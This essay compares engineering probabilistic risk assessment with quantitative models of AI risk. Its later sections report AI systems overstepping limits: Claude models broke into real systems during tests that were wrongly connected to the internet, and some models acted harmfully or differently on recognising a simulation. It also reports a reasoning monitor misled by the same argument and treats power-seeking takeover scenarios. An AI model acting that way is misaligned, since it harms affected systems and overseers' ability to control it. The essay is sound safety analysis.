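Tests with many questions are more convincing. In experiments with various groups, people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2 percent of the time, but the ranges missed it 20 to 50 percent of the time. In another experiment, 66 people chose the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right.

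| Odds stated | Share that should be right | Share that was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 53% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 71% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 90% |

When lay people answered quiz questions and gave odds that their answers were correct, the odds were about right up to 3 to 1. Beyond that, the stated odds rose much faster than the accuracy, and answers given at a million to one were wrong one time in ten. A lecture on probability and calibration helped only somewhat. Most participants in the follow-up studies were willing to bet on their odds, and they lost money, which the researchers gave back. Because the studies tested lay people on quiz questions, the figures don't carry over directly to engineers.

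Physicists have made the same kind of error when estimating constants such as the speed of light and the charge of the electron. Fischhoff reproduces successive estimates with their stated uncertainties. The estimates were extremely close to one another, but new values often fell outside the range physicists had previously thought plausible.

In the 1990s the physicist Alexander Shlyakhter studied the size of such misses by comparing old values of physical constants with newer ones, and past forecasts of population and energy use with actual outcomes. He divided each error by the uncertainty originally stated. Large misses were far more common than they would be on a bell curve, and an exponential curve fit them better. On a bell curve, the chance of missing by more than four standard errors is about 1 in 16,000. On an exponential curve, where the chance of missing by more than x standard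 errors is e^(−x), it is about 1 in 55.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to test experts before relying on them. The analyst first asks them for ranges on questions in their own field whose answers are known or soon will be. On the real question, the analyst gives more weight to experts whose ranges contained about the right share of the answers and were not needlessly wide. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2018) reviewed 33 such studies with 320 experts. About 70 percent of the experts failed a statistical test that a well-calibrated expert would fail only 5 percent of the time. Weighted combinations of the experts' judgments did much better.

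When experts estimate the chance of a rare accident, the questions used to test their judgment have to be about more common events, such as pump failures. An expert who does well on those questions may still misjudge the chance of a meltdown.

Weather forecasters show that good calibration is possible. Fischhoff reports that when they forecast a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. They have records of how often it rains and a great deal of practice, and they learn within a day or so whether it rained. A PRA analyst who estimates an accident frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year will almost certainly not find out during their career whether the estimate was right. Making people explain why their answer might be wrong reduced overconfidence in experiments, and this technique doesn't require waiting for an accident.

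### WASH-1400's ranges

The Lewis group concluded that WASH-1400 understated its uncertainty. Slovic and colleagues quote the group's reasons, which included too little data, poor statistics and uncertainties that were carried inconsistently through the calculation. They add that WASH-1400's method for setting ranges had produced a high degree of overconfidence in experiments.

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Cooke compared WASH-1400's 90 percent ranges for several initiating events and system failures with the values that Oak Ridge had later estimated from reports of operating events. Most of Oak Ridge's values fell outside the ranges. This is consistent with Oak Ridge's finding that many inputs were within a factor of 10 of the reports, because if a range extends only a factor of 3 either way, an operating value that differs from the estimate by a factor of 8 is well outside it.

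WASH-1400's range for its final result, the core-melt frequency, has matched the accident record better. Its upper limit was about 3 × 10⁻⁴ core melts per reactor-year. Three accidents in 21,000 reactor-years is a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is inside the range, and the rate from Raju's longer list of six accidents is just inside it. Oak Ridge's estimate for the 1970s was 6 to 15 times the upper limit, but it was very uncertain.

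Narrow ranges also make the risk look lower, because they lower the mean. If the median core melt frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the mean is 8 × 10⁻⁵ when the 90 percent range extends a factor of 5 either way, and 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ when it extends a factor of 20.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a well-calibrated range assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is correct. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

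P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second part of the sum is then 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Once a claimed probability is this small, making it smaller has almost no effect on the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. With the same two assumptions about flaws, the total risk would still be 1 in a million.

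Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty can lower a middling probability as easily as raise it, but tends to raise an estimate of 1 in a billion because almost any alternative is higher. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the weighted average of the two answers is about 1 in 10 million.

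The result depends on two guesses. Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw from retractions of biomedical papers. Journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, according to a statistical model, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, and many serious errors never lead to one, so retractions are a rough guide at best. For PRAs, 1 in 1,000 looks much too low. The teams that analysed the ammonia store, for example, gave estimates for one pipe that differed by a factor of 20,000.

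The chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea what it is for the collider. If it could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, and the chance of a flaw is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the total chance of a catastrophe is between 2 in a billion and 1 in 10,000. The figure of 1 in a million is therefore only an illustration.

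Past errors are not enough to determine this second number. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, a flaw in the predictions led directly to harm. The designers overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The safety case for another particle collider, the RHIC in New York, relied partly on the Earth and stars having survived natural particle collisions. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. They corrected for this and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

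For an established industry, we can use the accident record to estimate the accident frequency if an assessment is flawed. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that Areva's figure for the EPR, 7 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, rests on a serious flaw. If it does, assume the reactor is only as safe as past ones, which had a frequency of about 1 in 7,000 per reactor-year. The combined estimate is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, about twenty times Areva's figure. With a 1 in 100 chance of a flaw, the combined estimate is three times Areva's figure. The same correction barely changes WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000, which is already close to the historical rate.

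Ord and colleagues recommend using independent arguments to reduce the risk of a flaw. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. But arguments can share an error, like the belief about petrol vapour before Buncefield. If a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, the chance that both are wrong is about 1 in 10,000.

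### NASA's multiplier

For new systems, Benjamin and colleagues propose a simpler correction, multiplying the PRA's result by a factor between 1 and 10 to allow for unknown and underappreciated risks. The factor depends on how new the technology is, how much time pressure the project is under, whether managers put safety ahead of cost and schedule, and how hierarchical the management is.

| Multiplier | Conditions | Basis |
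|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights |
| About 2 | Little time pressure, safety first, familiar technology | Delta's first 75 flights |
| About 3 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least as important as safety | Atlas's first 75 flights |
| About 3 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety first and open management | The Shuttle's first 75 flights, if it had already had the improvements made after Columbia |
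| About 5 | Significant time pressure and new technology, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, hierarchical management | The Shuttle's first 75 flights, with support from reactors and human error data |
| Up to 10 | Extreme time pressure, new technology, safety well behind cost or schedule | First 75 flights of Soyuz and Molniya |

An engineer can use the multiplier to set a stricter target. NASA's threshold for the first two Artemis landing missions is a 1 in 30 chance of losing the crew. With a multiplier of 5, the PRA's estimate could be no higher than 1 in 150. The multiplier is only for a PRA that tries to include everything, and isn't meant to make up for known dangers that were left out, such as the several kinds of dam failure that Duke omitted.

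The multiplier shrinks as a system gains experience. In the curves Benjamin and colleagues fitted, the total risk falls as e^(−0.018n) after n flights. If the known risk stays the same, a multiplier of 5 would reach 1 after about 90 flights, and a multiplier of 10 after about 130. A rocket that flew once a year would need around a century. The Shuttle's first 25 flights showed that flying alone is not enough to shrink the multiplier.

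The numbers in the table come mainly from four families of launch vehicles, which is too few to separate the effects of time pressure, new technology, priorities and management style. One row is based on a hypothetical Shuttle. For Delta, Benjamin and colleagues found almost no hidden risk at the start, yet the table gives a multiplier of about 2. The early rockets had no PRAs, so their "known" risk is an estimate made afterwards from the flight record.

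Benjamin and colleagues also point to the costs of large space projects, which tend to reach three to five times the first estimate. By 2013, the expected cost of the James Webb Space Telescope had risen 3.6-fold after adjusting for inflation. They think similar pressures may cause the errors in both cost and risk estimates. That is plausible, but we can't infer the right factor for accidents from a factor of about 4 for costs.

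Accident records from other industries provide a rough check on the multiplier. A multiplier of 5 would raise WASH-1400's estimate to about five accidents in the world's 21,000 reactor-years, with a 23 percent chance of three or fewer. Benjamin and colleagues used the reactor record to support the multiplier, so this isn't an independent test. The chemical plants Taylor studied had perhaps 7 to 10 times as many accidents as predicted, which is near the top of the scale, though he may have compared different quantities.

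For the tsunami hazard at Fukushima, the newer model's frequency for a wave higher than the one in 2011 was hundreds of times the old model's, so no multiplier in the table would have been large enough to correct the old estimate. A multiplier that works for the average of many PRAs can still be far too small for the PRA with the largest omission.

A multiplier can also mislead an engineer who is choosing between improvements. Benjamin and colleagues argue that fixing known dangers usually reduces unknown ones too. For instance, the in-orbit inspections introduced after the Columbia accident could find damage from meteoroids as well as from foam. They accept that this doesn't hold for a narrow fix.

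Suppose the invented plant has a calculated core damage frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and hidden dangers that add another 4 × 10⁻⁵. A third generator would cut the calculated part to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. If the owner multiplied that by 5 to allow for hidden dangers, the reported total would be about 8 × 10⁻⁶. But if the generator didn't reduce the hidden dangers, the true total would still be above 4 × 10⁻⁵.

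## How numerical models of AI risk are built

Since 2025, several groups have built models of AI risk that borrow from PRA. Most cover people misusing AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons, so the initiating event is someone's decision to attack, rather than a broken pipe. A few cover misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

The research organisation SaferAI has published the most detailed numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events by the probability that the whole sequence succeeds and by the harm if it does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by an amateur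 with $1,000 to spend to espionage by a major state.

### A ransomware attack without AI

In one of the nine scenarios, a criminal gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a program connected to the internet. The gang steals the company's data, encrypts the files and demands a ransom. The first task is to estimate the yearly damage from such attacks if the gangs had no useful AI.

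Nobody has counted these gangs, so Murray and colleagues estimate their number by narrowing down a larger group. They estimate that 700 criminal groups and individuals attack with ransomware supplied by others, and assume that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They assume that 40 percent of the gangs attack companies of this size, 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29 percent of those break in this way. That leaves 9.3 gangs, which they round to 10, with a range from 1 to 40.

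The modellers estimate that each gang makes 200 attacks a year. They settled on this figure after three calculations gave different results: 150 from the working time available, 350 from past successes and 400 from the income needed to keep a gang motivated. They take the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics.

| Step | Most likely probability of success | 90 percent range |
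|---|---|---|
| Break in through the flaw | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Find the important data and systems | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60% to 90% |
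| All nine steps | 6.4% | |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, as in an event tree, so multiplying them is valid even though the steps are related. Most of the values are judgements that draw on industry surveys. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and, on average, $165,000 in ransom (a 30 percent chance of paying $550,000). The yearly damage is then:

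10 gangs × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

Murray and colleagues check part of this figure against reported ransom payments. If everyone in the trade earned as much per person as these gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with a reported $813 million in 2024. The two totals are reasonably close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled damage.

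The inputs are less consistent with each other. The figure of 350 attacks is based on the assumption that a gang succeeds about 35 times a year, but a gang that made 200 attacks, each with a 6.4 percent chance of success, would succeed only about 13 times. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so there is little data to show which number is closer to the truth.

### Adding AI to the model

Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to estimate how much AI would help the gangs. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. An expert estimates how each input would change if the gangs had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

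Some inputs match a benchmark better than others. BountyBench includes attacks on internet-facing programs, so it is relevant to breaking in. Neither BountyBench nor Cybench tests negotiating a ransom, but the model uses Cybench for this, partly because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt the files.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached made estimates for the ransomware scenario. For each input and difficulty level, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then revised their answers. With ten inputs and five difficulty levels, each expert had to make 50 estimates.

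Using human experts for all nine scenarios would have been too much work, so an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the estimates for every scenario except ransomware. It answered as five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst, and one human expert checked for implausible values. The model also made estimates for the ransomware scenario so that they could be compared with the human experts' estimates. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 percent lower.

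Both groups were sometimes inconsistent. One human expert apparently ignored the figure without AI and gave a value a third of it. The AI model sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve harder tasks would help the gangs less.

### What the simulation produces

The simulation works like the one in a PRA, except that in each of its 100,000 runs the computer picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's ranges. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, whereas Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

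The table uses the AI model's estimates for the ransomware scenario. The "late 2025" column is for the best AI models of October 2025, and the last column is for a model that can solve every task in both benchmarks. The rows above the simulated results use the most likely value of each input.

| | Without AI | Late 2025 AI | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
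| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Yearly damage, by multiplication | $102 million | $260 million | $590 million |
| Yearly damage, most likely simulated value | | $103 million | $196 million |
| 90 percent range of the simulation | | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

Multiplying single values gives $102 million in damage without AI and $260 million with AI for late 2025, about two and a half times as much. The simulation gives $103 million with AI, but this isn't comparable with the $102 million because the methods differ. The simulated value is lower than $260 million because the ranges for several steps extend much further down than up. The most likely chance of breaking in, for instance, is 66 percent, but the range goes down to 18 percent.

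The top of the range for late 2025 is about 200 times the bottom. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, its mean is about $450 million, more than four times the most likely value. The mean is the figure to compare with actual losses.

The human experts expected much larger increases from AI, in some cases more than ten times the AI model's figure. They also disagreed more about quantities as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

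Simulated damage was higher with late 2025 AI than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The AI model's output attributed the decreases to current tools hindering skilled attackers. However, the model also tended to give narrower ranges than the original ones, which lowers the mean and may explain part of the decreases.

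Murray and colleagues assume in their model that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, as if it had no safeguards. They also leave out any new defences that companies might adopt. Both choices raise the estimate, but the model also omits entirely new kinds of attack. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and suggest using the model to compare risks and find where AI helps attackers most.

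Errors in the inputs may also be linked. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that could be linked, and there is little data for estimating any of these links. SaferAI's simulation accounts for some of them by taking all the values in each run from the same expert and tying them to benchmark scores.

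### Bands, networks and ratings

Other researchers avoid exact probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from a list of a system's characteristics, including its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use. Assessors ask what harm each could lead to, trace the path in both directions and record their reasoning in a workbook. They estimate the probability of a harmful scenario as:

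P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

The assessors place the probability of harm in a band that may span a factor of ten or more, then combine it with the severity of the harm to get one of ten risk levels. The inputs are the assessors' judgements, and the width of the band shows part of the uncertainty. Bands avoid false precision but can hide large changes. If a band runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the probability could rise ninefold and still be in the same band.

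*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which factors influence others. SaferAI's model is a simple Bayesian network that follows a single attack, while this one covers the wider system, including defences. It is meant to give the probability that a threat has crossed a limit set in advance. Crossing that limit could trigger an audit or a pause in releasing a model. The main case study is phishing.

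The inputs to a Bayesian network can come from tests, incident reports and experts, and an analyst can update the result as evidence arrives. But the number of inputs grows quickly as factors depend on more of the others. A yes-or-no factor that depends on three others needs 8 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, such as attackers adapting to defences that were built in response to earlier attacks.

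*CENTRY* (November 2026) is a model meant to keep a risk estimate current as an AI system changes. Its inputs are risk ratings for the system's data, hardware and algorithms. It defines overall risk as expected harm, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Those probabilities depend on where and how people use the system, so the same system can have different risks in different settings.

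### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Modellers of cyberattacks can consult decades of incident records, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), in discussing how to apply SaferAI's method to biological attacks, points out that no comparable database exists for them. Estimates of how much AI would help attackers must therefore come mainly from experts reasoning about attacks that have not happened. The paper recommends that these experts include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence, as well as people who can interpret AI test results.

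The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked for the total probability directly instead of calculating it from steps. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. The question concerned the year 2028, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

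The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent a year. This rose to 1.5 percent if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the expected toll would rise from 300 to 1,500 deaths a year, and it would be higher if a typical epidemic killed more. Readers also need the spread of the experts' answers, which a median doesn't show.

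The Forecasting Research Institute later tested some forecasters on the results of a randomised trial that the company Active Site had run to measure how much AI models helped people with laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting contests, predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology.

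After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. They also predicted that if a future trial found AI made people five times as successful, the chance of an epidemic would double. Their estimates moved much closer together, but they had seen each other's forecasts, so they may have been copying one another as well as responding to the evidence.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk implied by a specific test result. Suppose AI enabled an extra 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The paper estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. It puts the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

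Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The final figure depends as much on this number as on the probability. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, but their uncertainty was high.

### Catastrophe in six steps

The best-known estimate of the risk from misaligned AI comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

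| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes and carries out plans | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making systems that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
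| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |
| All six steps | 5% |

All six inputs are one person's judgement and don't come from benchmark scores or a simulation. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent. Small changes in the inputs are enough to produce such a rise. If each of the first five probabilities increases by 15 percent of its value, for example from 40 to 46 percent, the total doubles.

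Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave overall probabilities from less than 0.001 percent to more than 75 percent, a range that shows far more uncertainty than his single figure. But because the estimate is split into steps, two people with very different totals can see which probabilities they dispute.

### What developers publish

AI companies mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for how likely it is to cause harm, according to Murray and colleagues' methodology paper. A typical threshold is whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues argue that such phrases identify the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

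Some developers also write safety cases, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Researchers have proposed assigning a probability to each claim in the argument. High confidence in the conclusion then requires even higher confidence in every claim. If ten independent claims are each 99 percent certain, the chance that all ten are true is about 90 percent.

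Anthropic has published several reports on the risk of catastrophe from its Claude models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's August 2026 report sets out a formal model of misalignment risk, according to the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The report also covers biological and chemical weapons and the automation of research.

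The overall rating for misalignment is still given as a word rather than a number. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it went from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. Dam engineers often use a standard scale to turn such words into probabilities. Readers would need a similar scale to know whether "low" means 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000.

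The same report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. In a PRA, a safety system that is switched off counts as unavailable, however rarely it fails when on. An analyst who knew only the filters' error rate in tests would have missed this gap in coverage.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this claim, but that does not mean METR found the risk to be high.

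METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate outside the companies' control.

Regulators have so far quantified harm more readily than probability. For example, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it does not set a numerical probability for "plausibly".

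The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks. Jackson and colleagues note that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that researchers have not agreed on which methods qualify. A company that sorts its risks into broad bands and one that simulates losses in dollars could therefore both argue that they comply.

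## What the engineering record implies for AI risk models

Nobody can compare an AI risk model with a record of AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Jackson and colleagues describe a dilemma in which modellers need outcomes to show that a model is valid, but build the model to help prevent those outcomes. The errors engineers have made in PRAs suggest where to look for errors in AI risk models, but not how large those errors are. Most of the parallels between the two fields are inferred rather than measured.

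### Thin data and untested conditions

Engineers can count how often pumps fail to start, but AI modellers have no such counts for most of their inputs. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues concluded that benchmark scores can indicate whether an ability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped an attacker. As more attackers use AI, data on attacks without it will also become scarce, so modellers will lose the baseline they need to measure its effect. AI risk models therefore resemble dam engineers' event trees in that most of their probabilities are judgements.

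The designers of Fukushima's defences had no record of a wave as high as the one in 2011. AI evaluators can also lack tests hard enough to find a model's limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on its abilities. The highest setting in SaferAI's cyberattack risk model is an AI that solves every task in two benchmarks, so the risk model can't distinguish that AI from a stronger one.

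METR instead relied partly on the trend from earlier models, and judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on it. Extrapolating from smaller earthquakes off Fukushima would have worked better than assuming that the largest on record was the largest possible. But trends don't always continue, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sudden changes as models grow among the limitations of its assessment.

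### Safeguards that fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the arithmetic for layers of protection. If five techniques each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 10 billion. As with backup pumps, that chance is higher if failures share a cause. It rises to about 1 in 1,000 if a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all five. The tenth is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this fraction for AI safeguards.

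AI models appear to share errors when they write software. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 problems to twelve models. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. Across many pairs of models, errors also became more alike as the models became more capable. A developer who uses one AI model to check another should therefore expect less protection than the models' separate error rates imply.

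In four cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The testers were relying on this barrier, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems.

Anthropic later checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught these incidents. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious one, because after reading that reasoning it also classified the environment as simulated. The same argument would have defeated both the model's own restraint and the monitor, much as one electrical surge at Forsmark disabled two emergency power systems. Anthropic found that other safeguards would have blocked the attack, so using different kinds of protection helps.

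### Conduct and missing scenarios

The open connection came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests, not from a worn-out component. The gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters also had an organisational cause. After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

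Developers must also decide which dangers to assess. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 report that it focused on a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks. The August report's argument on misalignment has a separate step claiming that its "threat modeling is sufficient". Stating this claim openly lets reviewers challenge it, but the fault tree experiments suggest that people find it hard to notice what a list leaves out. Anthropic's tests before release had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its intended limits.

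Jackson and colleagues argue that PRA suits engineered systems because analysts can broadly list their failure modes in advance, which they can't do for general-purpose AI. The engineering record suggests that this is a difference of degree. Dam engineers seldom considered the failure mechanism that destroyed the Edenville dam, and safety assessments of fuel depots left out explosions like the one at Buncefield. Since AI risk models cover only some of the possible scenarios, Jackson and colleagues suggest reading many of the models' results as lower bounds.

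### Where the comparison breaks down

Reactors of similar design run for decades, so analysts can add up thousands of reactor-years. AI developers replace their models within months, and Anthropic expects to publish a new risk report every three to six months. Safe operation of one model is only partial evidence that the next will be safe. Even if the risk stayed constant, the record would build up too slowly. For example, ruling out a yearly epidemic risk of 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence would take 200 years without an epidemic.

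AI misuse also involves people who adapt. They can attack when a safeguard is off, whereas nobody times an accidental pipe break for when the backup pump is out of service. Suppose a filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests when it is on, and is off 1 percent of the time. If the requests come at random times, about 2 percent get through. If attackers learn when the filter is off and make half of their requests then, about 50 percent get through.

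An AI model may also change its behaviour when it recognises a test. Anthropic built a simulated version of the most serious cybersecurity incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have behaved better with real systems, or they might have mistaken those for simulations. The crews in the Halden experiments also knew they were in a simulator, but nobody suspected them of changing their behaviour to pass a test.

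### Errors in both directions

Some modelling choices, such as SaferAI's decision to leave out safeguards and new defences, make AI look more dangerous than it is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes a related criticism, that developers have mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and not how likely that harm is. Limits set this way can be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may strengthen its defences.

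Treating every step as necessary has the opposite effect. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, an attack succeeds only if the gang both steals the data and encrypts the files, which gives a 6.4 percent chance of success. But a gang might be able to demand a ransom after doing only one. If so, and if failing at one doesn't affect the chance of the other, the chance of success rises to about 10 percent. Adding steps to a model also tends to lower the probability unless the modeller looks for ways around each one.

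These errors could partly cancel, as they sometimes do in PRAs, but nobody knows whether they do in AI risk models. If reactor or dam PRAs erred in one direction, that is only weak evidence that a particular AI risk model errs in the same direction.

### Forecasts that have come due

Researchers can already check only a few AI risk forecasts, and some of these are about biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect AI models to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched such a team within months of the survey. The experts had named this ability among those that would raise the chance of an epidemic.

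Forecasters made the opposite error about laboratory work. In the Active Site trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet. Others also had AI models from summer 2025, including some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

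| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about 5 successes among 76 people without AI and 4 among 77 with it. If the true success rate with AI had been 27 percent, the chance of 4 or fewer successes would have been about 1 in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16 percent, it would have been about 1 in 280. But the trial was too small to show that AI made no difference, because its results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a fifth or nearly tripling it.

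Experts therefore underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. The second error matters more for risk models that use test scores to estimate how much AI helps attackers. However, the trial tested novices using AI models that are now more than a year old, so it provides little evidence about what trained biologists could do with the models of late 2026.

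The institute also scored the forecasters on 12 questions with known answers. The 15 best scorers were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate for a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole group. The difference is small, given that the middle half of all estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. Doing well on these questions does not show that someone can estimate the chance of an epidemic.

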